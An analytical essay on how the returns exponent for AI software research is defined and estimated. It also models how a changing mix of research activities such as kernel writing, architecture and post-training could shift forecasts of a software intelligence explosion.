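# How a changing mix of AI research activities could change the returns to AI research

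## What does the returns exponent measure?

AI software research is the part of AI research that improves systems without adding computing hardware. It covers model design, the choice of training data, training, and the programs around a finished model. AI systems already do a growing share of this work. Forecasts of what happens once they do all of it depend heavily on the returns exponent, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With each doubling of effort, efficiency doubles if r is 1, quadruples if r is 2, and rises by about 41% if r is 0.5.

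Research effort here means thinking work by people or AI, measured in units of one researcher's output. The definition uses cumulative effort because doubling a company's staff does not immediately make its software twice as good. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count 200 people working for a year as twice the input of 100 people over the same period.

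Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power that a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That requirement fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency. Some improvements give a model a new ability without saving computing power, so they must be converted into equivalent doublings. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts such an improvement as one doubling if it adds as much to AI's total output of thinking work as a doubling of efficiency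 would.

### The work behind the number

Very different kinds of work go into software progress:

- Architecture research changes the structure of the neural network. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the field's switch from the LSTM, a network that reads text one word after another, to the transformer, which takes in a whole passage at once.
- Optimizer research improves the procedure that adjusts a network's internal weights during training. In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues had a neural network learn such a procedure, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites as an early case of AI helping with AI research.
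- Data work settles what a model learns from. Developers filter web pages, for instance, or have one model write training text for another, as Microsoft did for its Phi models.
- Kernel writing speeds up the small programs, or kernels, that each carry out one operation on an AI chip. A kernel that runs at 50% of the possible efficiency can at best become twice as fast, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.
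- Post-training follows the first large training run and shapes a model's skills and behaviour. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. It helped turn text predictors into assistants.
- Scaffolding is the prompts, tools and software that let a model work as an agent. Connecting a model to a web browser is scaffolding, and so is chaining several models together.

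### The growth equation

Most forecasts put all of this into an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in a whole economy:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, usually its algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is the research effort at that moment. The two Greek letters represent two separate reasons why more effort may produce less progress than hoped.

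The first, λ (lambda), measures how much adding researchers who work at the same time speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. The gain is usually smaller because researchers repeat each other's experiments and have to coordinate, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 41%.

The second, β (beta), measures how much harder ideas get to find as A grows. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software, E^λ · A^(−β). For a team of fixed size, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, each doubling takes the team twice as long as the one before. Ord calls this "fishing out", an economists' term for the easiest ideas being found first.

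The returns exponent is the ratio of the two, r = λ/β. To see why, suppose that research effort grows steadily, as it roughly has in AI. Each doubling of effort multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^λ, and each doubling of software divides it by 2^β. These effects cancel, keeping the growth rate constant, when software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. Under steady growth, cumulative effort doubles just as often as current effort, so this ratio matches the definition of r above. We can therefore measure r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, as Cunningham and colleagues recommend. If effort doubles once a year and efficiency doubles one and a half times a year, r is 1.5.

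Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β rather than λ/β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ otherwise.

### Why the threshold is 1

As long as progress depends on human researchers, an r above 1 does not make progress feed on itself, because better software does not produce more people. This changes once AI does all the research.

Suppose the stock of chips is fixed. If A measures how efficiently AI systems run, then doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to software: E = kA, where k is a constant. If A measures how efficiently developers can train AI systems, raising A makes the AI researchers more capable instead of more numerous. In that case, E = kA holds only if research output rises in proportion to A. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls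 this assumption "potentially questionable".

Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = (kA)^λ · A^(1−β) = c · A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ,

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = c · A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of software now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and uses up easier ideas, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth gets faster as software improves. If the two are equal, software keeps doubling at regular intervals. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last.

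Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one needs 50% more papers than the one before, the second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and later ones are shorter still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the first. If λ is 1, r is about 0.63 in the slowing case and about 1.7 in the accelerating case.

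Software can still improve a great deal when r is below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings improve software about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

### A worked example

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the equation, which gives a returns exponent of about 1.39. These values are averages of the central estimates for three fields of AI in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

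Doubling the workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. The harder ideas divide it by 2^1.01, or 2.01. The net effect is a factor of 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They let the first doubling take 4.5 months, roughly today's pace for training efficiency. The next ones take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about half a month. Together:

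4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Taken literally, the equation implies that software would reach infinity about two months later, but Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because physical limits constrain what a given set of chips can do.

The estimate of 1.40 for λ is odd. λ is usually read as at most 1, as Ord states, because researchers get in each other's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Cutting λ to 1 and leaving β alone would lower r to 0.99, just under the threshold for acceleration. That is probably too harsh, since both values come from the same data, and growth rates determine the ratio of λ to β more precisely than either value. Lowering both and keeping their ratio is fairer. Progress then still accelerates, but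 more slowly, because r determines whether it accelerates and the gap between λ and β determines how quickly.

The example also leaves out shortages of computing power or data. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, but in the example the number of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers multiplies. Davidson and Houlden account for this by treating research input as a combination of thinking work and computing power for experiments. In their median case each has a weight of one half, which halves the effective λ. With Chan and colleagues' values, that alone would lower r to 0.69.

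The table applies the same equation to each case, always with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| Case | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until the pace is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| Same r, λ lowered to 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| λ lowered to 1, β unchanged | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% | never |
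| Computing power fixed, with half the weight | 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 124% | never |

The 17-month figure is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 works out to one doubling about every nine months, and starting at that pace would lengthen the 17 months to nearly three years. But the 4.5-month starting point excludes the effect of a huge AI workforce suddenly arriving, which Davidson and Houlden treat separately. They guess that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. An eightfold jump would shorten the 17 months to about two.

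Another assumption is that λ and β stay constant as software improves 512-fold (nine doublings). Ho and Whitfill warn that economists developed the equation for economies in which research staff and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An automated research workforce could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and no data show that the equation holds for growth that fast.

The equation is also continuous, meaning that every small improvement feeds back into research immediately. Ord objects that feedback takes time, because somebody has to build and train the improved system before it can do research. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier training runs can last three months or more, while the last doubling in their example takes half a month. For progress to be that fast, either training runs must become much shorter or most of the late progress must come from improvements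 that don't need a new run.

### One A and one E

That second possibility would change the mix of research. Forethought suggests that if computing power runs short, research could shift towards fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, where experiments need little compute. The growth equation cannot represent such a shift because it has only one A and one E, so an hour of kernel writing counts the same as an hour of architecture research. Davidson and Houlden list this as a limitation of their model, which does not distinguish between AI systems that generate synthetic data and those that design new algorithms.

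The values of λ and β are estimated from years with a particular research mix, meaning the way people divided their effort among these activities. The resulting r is therefore an aggregate exponent for all AI software research. Individual activities, such as kernel writing and architecture research, may have quite different activity exponents. If automation moves effort from one activity to another, the aggregate exponent can change even if every activity exponent stays the same. This is a composition effect, and a forecast that uses the historical r assumes it is zero. The actual size and direction of the effect depend on how the activities make up E.

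## Which research do the published estimates cover?

All published values of the aggregate exponent are estimated from historical data. An analyst picks a field of AI, finds one time series for research effort and another for efficiency, and takes the ratio of their growth rates.

Suppose a field had 1,000 active researchers at the start of a six-year period and 8,000 at the end, with steady growth in between. Effort doubled three times. Over the same years, the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard fell to a sixteenth, so efficiency doubled four times. Then

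r = log₂ 16 / log₂ 8 = 4/3 ≈ 1.33.

The estimate of r depends only on how much effort and efficiency grew. If the true number of researchers was twice as high in every year, effort still doubled three times and r stays the same. But errors in measured growth do change r. It is 2 if effort really grew only fourfold, and 1 if efficiency rose eightfold instead of sixteenfold.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. Unless growth is steady, the method can mislead when there is little gain from adding researchers who work at the same time (a small λ). A year of work by 8,000 people then adds little more than a year of work by 1,000, and the rise in efficiency depends mostly on how long the field has existed.

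Estimating λ and β separately requires efficiency measurements from at least four dates. Computer chess has such a record because developers updated the open-source engine Stockfish throughout 2013–2024. Most fields of AI have only a single average growth rate. For those fields, an analyst can start with a broad range of plausible values for λ and β and work out which combinations fit the observed growth. With so little data, the chosen starting range partly determines the answer. Even with better records, Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

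Forecasters apply estimates from particular fields to software research as a whole. For example, *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, has a default return of 1.25 for all software research, based on work by Erdil and colleagues on fields that include computer vision and chess.

### Three fields of AI

Ho and Whitfill applied the same approach to computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They took efficiency growth in each field from earlier studies and the growth of effort from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers. Chan and colleagues say the effort series counts the unique authors who published in a field, but Ho and Whitfill describe it as the number of papers. If researchers became more prolific, the number of papers would grow faster than the number of authors, and using it would give a lower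 r.

The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The table shows the 90% intervals next to those from the earlier study. A 90% interval contains the true value with 90% probability if the model and the data are right.

| Field | Erdil and colleagues | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.821–2.420 | 0.727–2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.459–3.673 | 0.380–2.708 |
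| Language models | no estimate | 1.069–3.212 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers (logic puzzles) | 1.279–6.897 | no estimate |
| Linear programming (optimization under constraints) | 0.245–3.095 | no estimate |

Chan and colleagues report the newer intervals without labeling them by field. The highest must be for language models, because Ho and Whitfill write that the language model interval lies entirely above 1. The other two follow the order in which Ho and Whitfill present the fields, and the wider of them is consistent with the wide interval that Erdil and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

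Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort for language models: the staff and computing power of OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year and spending on computing power at about 1.3, while training efficiency grew at about 1.1, which means it tripled each year. They gave computing power a weight of 0.67, because they put its share of research spending at between 59% and 75%. That gives

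r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This is half the estimate from published papers, for the same kind of AI and much the same rate of progress.

### Data and judgement in the Forethought estimates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought started from Erdil and colleagues' computer vision estimate, which has a central value of 1.4. They also listed that study's central values for chess (0.8), reinforcement learning (1.6), satisfiability solvers (3.5) and linear programming (1.1), but considered them less relevant to frontier AI.

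Eth and Davidson added a rough estimate for algorithms of every kind. The median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Together, these rates suggest an r of about 4. They advise particular caution with this estimate, which makes sense because most programmers do not invent algorithms.

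The rest of their estimate is judgement. They thought that post-training, scaffolding and methods that let a model think faster might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities might raise it by up to another factor of two. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing and their scenario holds computing power fixed.

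Davidson and Houlden set out a similar chain of adjustments, with a number for each step.

| Step | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision compared with the number of researchers | 1.4 | Estimate from data |
| Training gains also make systems more capable (× 2) | 2.8 | Judgement, between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity |
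| Post-training, scaffolding and prompting (× 1.45) | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which new methods start to work (× 9/16) | 1.7 | Two measured doubling times, with a judgement about why they differ |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 | Judgement about how far away the limits are |

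The fifth step compares two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole difference to growing hardware, although the studies may differ for other reasons. In the last step, they assume that software can still improve by about ten orders of magnitude, that r falls in a straight line to zero over that range, and that three of the ten will be used up by 2030.

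The final 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Using 1.7 instead of 2 in the second step would lower the final value to 1.02, and using 2.5 would raise it to 1.5. Leaving out the factor for post-training and scaffolding would lower it from 1.2 to 0.83. Whether the median is above the threshold of 1 therefore depends on a guess about activities that the underlying data do not cover. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge the uncertainty by giving a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of their median to three times it.

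They also made a version of the estimate that ignores new capabilities and counts only how efficiently a finished system runs. A fourfold gain in training efficiency typically makes a system two to four times more efficient to run, so they lowered the estimate from 1.4 to about 1. They then raised it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely.

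### Who and what gets counted

The fields in these estimates do not correspond to activities such as kernel writing or post-training. The work that can raise the efficiency measure also differs from the work the effort measure counts.

| Estimate | Work that raises measured efficiency | What counts as effort |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Architectures and training methods for recognizing images | Authors of papers on both computer vision and deep learning |
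| Reinforcement learning | Methods that reach a given score with less practice | Authors of papers on reinforcement learning |
| Language models, from papers | Architecture, optimizer and data work for the first large training run | Authors of papers on both natural language processing and deep learning |
| Language models, from OpenAI | The same | OpenAI's staff, whatever they work on, and its spending on computing power |
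| Algorithms in general | Faster algorithms for problems with large datasets | American programmers and computer science graduates |
| Davidson and Houlden's median | Training methods in computer vision, plus assumed gains from new capabilities, post-training and scaffolding | Computer vision researchers |

Studies of training efficiency capture little of the gain from kernel writing, because they usually measure computing power in arithmetic operations. A faster kernel carries out the same operations in less time, which saves money without changing the count. These studies don't capture gains from scaffolding either, because developers add it after training.

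The published estimates cover only part of the gains from post-training. According to Epoch AI, developers publish too little about the computing power they use for it. The study behind the estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only the first large training run. Some later studies include part of the gains from post-training.

Estimates of r are too low if they include people who work on post-training in research effort but leave their results out of efficiency. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that 8,000 researchers also improved post-training enough to double efficiency twice more. The true r would then be 6/3 = 2 instead of 1.33. Chan and colleagues also give this omission as a reason to think that r is higher than the estimates.

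The correction is smaller if the original count left out the post-training researchers, because their effort must then be added along with their results. Davidson and Houlden's factor of 1.45 adds the results but keeps the growth rate of effort from computer vision. Post-training and scaffolding for language models started with very few people, so effort there has probably grown faster than in an older field. If so, 1.45 is too high.

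The effort count can also include people whose work cannot affect the efficiency measure. For example, a paper on natural language processing may be about translation or grammar and do nothing to make training language models more efficient. Including such papers doesn't bias r if they make up a constant share of the total. If their share grows, the count overstates the growth of relevant effort and the estimate of r is too low, while if their share shrinks, the estimate is too high.

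Ideas from other fields cause a similar problem. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and Ho and Whitfill point out that this idea owes much to computer vision. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed it. The resulting bias depends on which group grew faster. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base, which makes the estimate of r too low. Ho and Whitfill expect this to affect their OpenAI estimate. Universities have probably expanded their staff and computing power more slowly than AI companies, so including them would slow the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

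### Errors in measured efficiency

The pace of efficiency growth is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate for each field and assumed it was constant, although they think reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have raised it.

Epoch AI lists four estimates of how much less computing power language models need each year to reach a given performance. The central values range from a factor of 3 to 16, and one of the 95% intervals runs from 1.5 to 64. Epoch AI's own best guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

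Because r depends on the logarithm of this factor, replacing 3 with 10 roughly doubles r. The OpenAI-based estimate would rise from 0.96 to 2.0. Using the ends of Epoch AI's interval instead would give 0.6 and 3.4. These figures apply only to recent years, because Epoch AI is unsure whether progress was this fast before the rise of post-training.

Other errors exaggerate efficiency growth and so make r too high. When a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, analysts usually count only the computation used to train the small one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger BERT model's performance using 3% of the training computation, but only because BERT already existed. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is on other tasks.

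Some statistical studies also assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption can bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than one study found.

### Growing computing power

Computing power grew quickly throughout the years the AI estimates cover, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from research. Chan and colleagues conclude that this biases estimates of r upward for a scenario in which the stock of chips is fixed. This can happen in two ways.

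Some methods save more computing power in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that moved from the smaller run to the larger one would therefore measure a fourfold efficiency gain, or two doublings, without discovering anything. If two of the four doublings in the opening example came from larger runs, research produced only the other two, and r falls from 1.33 to 0.67. The experiment used very small training runs, so the size of the effect in frontier systems is uncertain.

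Researchers also use computing power to test their ideas, and the OpenAI figures show how much this can affect the estimates. Dividing efficiency growth by the growth of staff alone gives 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. Counting computing power as part of effort lowers this to 0.96. If computing power then stops growing and only the number of researchers rises, the exponent falls to labour's one-third share, or about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill apply the same reduction to their estimates from papers, which brings all of them below 1. The estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

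That reduction assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024. Their answer depended on how large experiments have to be. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power could easily replace each other. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, the two became strong complements, so a shortage of either held back progress.

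### Do the three fields really differ?

The intervals are too wide to show that research on language models pays off better than research on computer vision. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but all three intervals contain every value from 1.07 to 2.09.

The evidence that language models have the higher r is weak. If the errors in the two fields are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that they do is roughly 80%. The chance is also about 80% when language models are compared with reinforcement learning. With no evidence, it would be 50%, and statisticians usually ask for at least 95%.

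Even 80% is too high, because the intervals leave out most of the errors described above. For language models, measuring research input by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of by paper authors lowered r from 1.9 to 0.96. That change within one field is larger than the full range across the three fields, so the differences between fields are best treated as noise.

Even if returns to research differ between computer vision and language modelling, that difference would be weak evidence about the effect of the research mix. Researchers in both fields design architectures, improve optimizers and prepare data, so each field's estimate is an average over several activities.

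## How do separate activities combine into one exponent?

The aggregate exponent depends on both the exponent for each activity and how fast effort grows in that activity. Writing a separate growth equation for each activity shows why.

### A formula for the average

Let E_i be the research effort in activity i, such as kernel writing, and A_i the efficiency that this activity has reached. Each activity has its own λ and β:

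dA_i/dt = E_i^(λ_i) · A_i^(1−β_i)

Its activity exponent is r_i = λ_i/β_i. Overall efficiency A combines the activities:

log A = Σ w_i · log A_i

Here Σ means adding up over all activities, and the weight w_i is the number of doublings of A that come from one doubling of A_i. If kernels have a weight of 0.3, doubling the efficiency of every kernel multiplies A by 2^0.3, a gain of 23%. This gain doesn't depend on how far the other activities have progressed, so the formula leaves out cases in which a neglected activity holds back the rest.

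When effort in an activity grows steadily at rate g_i, its efficiency settles at a growth rate of r_i · g_i, for the same reason as in the equation for AI software as a whole. Overall efficiency then grows at Σ w_i r_i g_i. Total effort grows at Σ s_i g_i, where s_i is the activity's share of all research effort. Dividing one by the other gives the measured aggregate exponent:

r = Σ w_i r_i g_i / Σ s_i g_i

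The weights depend on what A measures. A faster kernel for running trained models lowers the cost of running AI researchers but not the cost of training. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the returns to running efficiency are similar. The pace of progress may differ. Their 4.5-month doubling time for training efficiency amounts to about sixfold a year, while the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. However, cheaper chips also lower these prices, so they are an imperfect measure of running efficiency.

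A small activity can matter a lot in the denominator if it grows fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues face the same problem with inputs instead of activities. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, but add the computing power that runs AI researchers as a separate input. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that internal coding agents' share of its research computing power had grown 100-fold in six months. That share cannot have started above 1%, and they assume that spending on the agents' computing power is still too small a part of the total to matter. This lets them set the growth of both effort and efficiency at a tripling per year, which gives a return of 1. If coding agents had made up 5% of research spending while growing at that pace, effort would have grown at a continuous rate of about 1.5 a year instead of 1.1, and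 the return would have been about 0.73.

### Shifting effort towards kernels

The values in this example are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Kernels | Architecture | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in overall efficiency (w) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Activity exponent (r) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Share of research effort (s) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weight × exponent | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

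If effort grows equally fast in every activity, the growth rate cancels and the aggregate exponent is 0.18 + 0.60 + 0.36 = 1.14. If A were defined to emphasize running costs more, kernels might have a weight of 0.5 and architecture only 0.2. The same research would then have an exponent of 0.96, which is below the threshold of 1.

Now let AI take over some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where checking a result is cheap, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures. Suppose that effort on kernels starts to grow 2.5 times as fast as before, effort on architecture a quarter as fast, and effort on post-training at the old rate. Total effort grows no faster than it did:

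0.2 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.00

Efficiency grows more slowly:

0.18 × 2.5 + 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.96

This composition effect lowers the aggregate exponent from 1.14 to 0.96.

If kernels and architecture swap exponents, the same shift towards kernels raises the average instead of lowering it. With an exponent of 1.5 for kernels and 0.6 for architecture, equal growth gives 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.36 = 1.05, and the shift raises this to about 1.55. Whether automation raises or lowers the average therefore depends on whether the activities it speeds up most have high or low returns.

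Whether an activity counts as "high" here depends on how much effort it already uses. Faster growth in one activity's effort raises the aggregate exponent when w_i r_i / s_i, the activity's contribution per unit of effort share, is larger than the current aggregate. With the original values, this ratio is 1.5 for architecture and 0.9 for both kernels and post-training. Post-training has a low ratio even though its exponent of 1.2 is above the average of 1.14, because it uses 40% of the effort and has only 30% of the weight. Doubling the growth of post-training effort would therefore lower the aggregate to 1.07.

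These effects are small if a developer divides its effort well. In the long run, a given amount of effort yields the most efficiency when each activity's share is proportional to w_i r_i. In the original example, that is about 16% for kernels, 53% for architecture and the rest for post-training. At that split the ratio is 1.14 for every activity, so the formula gives 1.14 whatever the growth rates are, as long as the shares haven't moved.

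Cunningham and colleagues use the same logic for inputs. They argue that a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes, and that even if the company doesn't fully optimize, its spending still reflects what it believes the inputs contribute. So a large composition effect requires some reason for effort to be badly divided. The jump to 1.55 happens because kernels started with 20% of the effort when 43% would have been best. A shortage of people who can write kernels could cause such a gap, which AI agents would then fill. But agents that can write kernels and do little else could also push the share of effort spent on kernels well above the best level.

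### When the imbalance lasts

The figures of 0.96 and 1.55 use the starting shares of effort, but those shares change because kernel work grows faster than everything else. If effort doubled once a year before the shift, kernel effort now doubles two and a half times a year and soon makes up most of the total.

| Years after the shift | Kernels' share of effort | Aggregate exponent, low returns to kernels (0.6) | Aggregate exponent, high returns to kernels (1.5) |
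|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.96 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 47% | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Long run | nearly 100% | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The exponent falls in both columns because kernels end up with nearly all the effort but still have only 30% of the weight in efficiency. In the long run, total effort grows as fast as kernel effort, at 2.5 times the old rate. Dividing 0.96 and 1.55 by 2.5 gives the last row.

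The exponent can fall without progress slowing. In the right-hand column, efficiency doubles about 1.55 times a year throughout, compared with 1.05 times before the shift. The exponent drops below 1 only because effort is growing even faster, and most of that effort goes to an activity whose contribution is limited by its weight. If the extra kernel-writing agents cost little to run, the lower exponent may not matter to a developer.

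The table also makes the upward effect look larger than it would be in real data, because it assumes each activity reaches its new pace immediately, whereas actual efficiency growth lags behind a change in effort. With λ set to 1 in all three activities, the exponent in the high-return case falls from 1.05 to 0.98 after six months and 0.91 after a year, rather than rising, because the shares of effort shift before the gains from kernels have fully arrived. In the low-return case it falls from 1.14 to 0.72 within the year.

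A milder imbalance leaves time for the measured exponent to rise. If kernel effort grows 1.3 times as fast as before and architecture effort 0.85 times as fast, the formula gives an exponent of 1.15 for the high-return case, and the measured value rises from 1.05 to a peak of about 1.09 in the second year. A composition effect that raises the exponent is therefore harder to detect than one that lowers it, and a fall in the measured exponent during rapid automation is weak evidence that the automated activity has low returns.

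### Levels, mixes and returns

A one-time gain in efficiency is easy to confuse with a composition effect. Suppose that AI agents double the efficiency of all of a company's existing kernels in a few months, with almost no research effort. This raises overall efficiency by 0.3 doublings, or 23%. If effort doubles once that year, efficiency doubles 1.44 times instead of 1.14, and an analyst with only that year's data would report an exponent of 1.44. The next year, the measured exponent returns to 1.14. The company keeps the 23% gain, but its research responds to additional effort as it did before.

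A single change in the research mix also ends up as a change in level. Let kernels go from 20% of effort to 60%, with architecture and post-training cut from 40% to 20% each, after which all three grow at the same rate g. The formula becomes

r = (0.18 + 0.60 + 0.36) · g / [(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) · g] = 1.14

The shares always add up to 1, so they drop out, leaving only the activity exponents and the weights. Neither has changed, so the measured exponent moves while the company is reorganizing and then returns to its old value.

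The new mix still leaves efficiency lower in the long run. On a steady path, an activity's efficiency is proportional to its effort raised to the power r_i. Tripling kernel effort therefore adds 0.18 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.29 doublings to overall efficiency, while halving the other two activities subtracts 0.60 + 0.36 = 0.96. Efficiency ends up 37% lower than it would have been, which puts the company about seven months behind if effort doubles every year. The composition effect persists only if some activities keep outgrowing others.

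The activity exponents can also change. Agents may use up the easier improvements within an activity, or researchers may be added faster than anyone can organize them. Trammell (2026) examines the second cause in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The standard growth equation allows progress to be arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. Trammell finds this implausible because engineers have to identify, carry out and test improvements over several rounds, so no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

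Trammell therefore limits useful research effort to whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example of this technology. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as raw effort grows, the standard equation holds. If it improves more slowly than effort grows but faster than the technology the research is meant to advance, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, with no further acceleration.

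In the kernel example, suppose effort grows at 2.5 times the old rate but the ability to use it in parallel still grows at the old rate. Kernels then add 0.18 to efficiency growth instead of 0.45, and the aggregate exponent is 0.69. The drop from 1.14 to 0.96 is still a composition effect. The further drop to 0.69 happens within kernel writing, where the exponent in effect falls from 0.6 to 0.24.

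Automation could also improve returns within an activity. Trammell notes that AI agents may develop better research judgement much faster than people do. They can also start from identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, which could produce a large one-time jump in how many of them can usefully work together. Researchers cannot use a single aggregate series to distinguish such a jump from a shift in the research mix or a change in returns. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. Because every group works on the same problem, the research mix stays constant and later ideas are equally hard to find for every group.

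### Progress that spills over

So far each activity has improved only through its own effort. In practice, faster kernels let architecture researchers run more experiments in a day, and a simpler architecture gives kernel writers fewer operations to speed up. To include such spillovers, let c_ij be the number of doublings that activity i gains from one doubling in activity j:

growth of A_i = r_i g_i + Σ c_ij · (growth of A_j)

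Suppose that each doubling of kernel efficiency adds half a doubling in architecture. With the original exponents and equal effort growth, kernels grow at 0.6 times the growth rate of effort and architecture at 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.8 times. The aggregate exponent rises from 1.14 to

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.26

After the shift towards kernels, the combined exponent is also 1.26. The spillover has raised the effective weight of kernels from 0.3 to 0.5, just enough to cancel the composition effect. A stronger spillover would make the combined exponent rise, even though kernels have the lowest exponent of the three activities. An analyst who estimated each exponent separately and ignored spillovers would then wrongly predict a fall.

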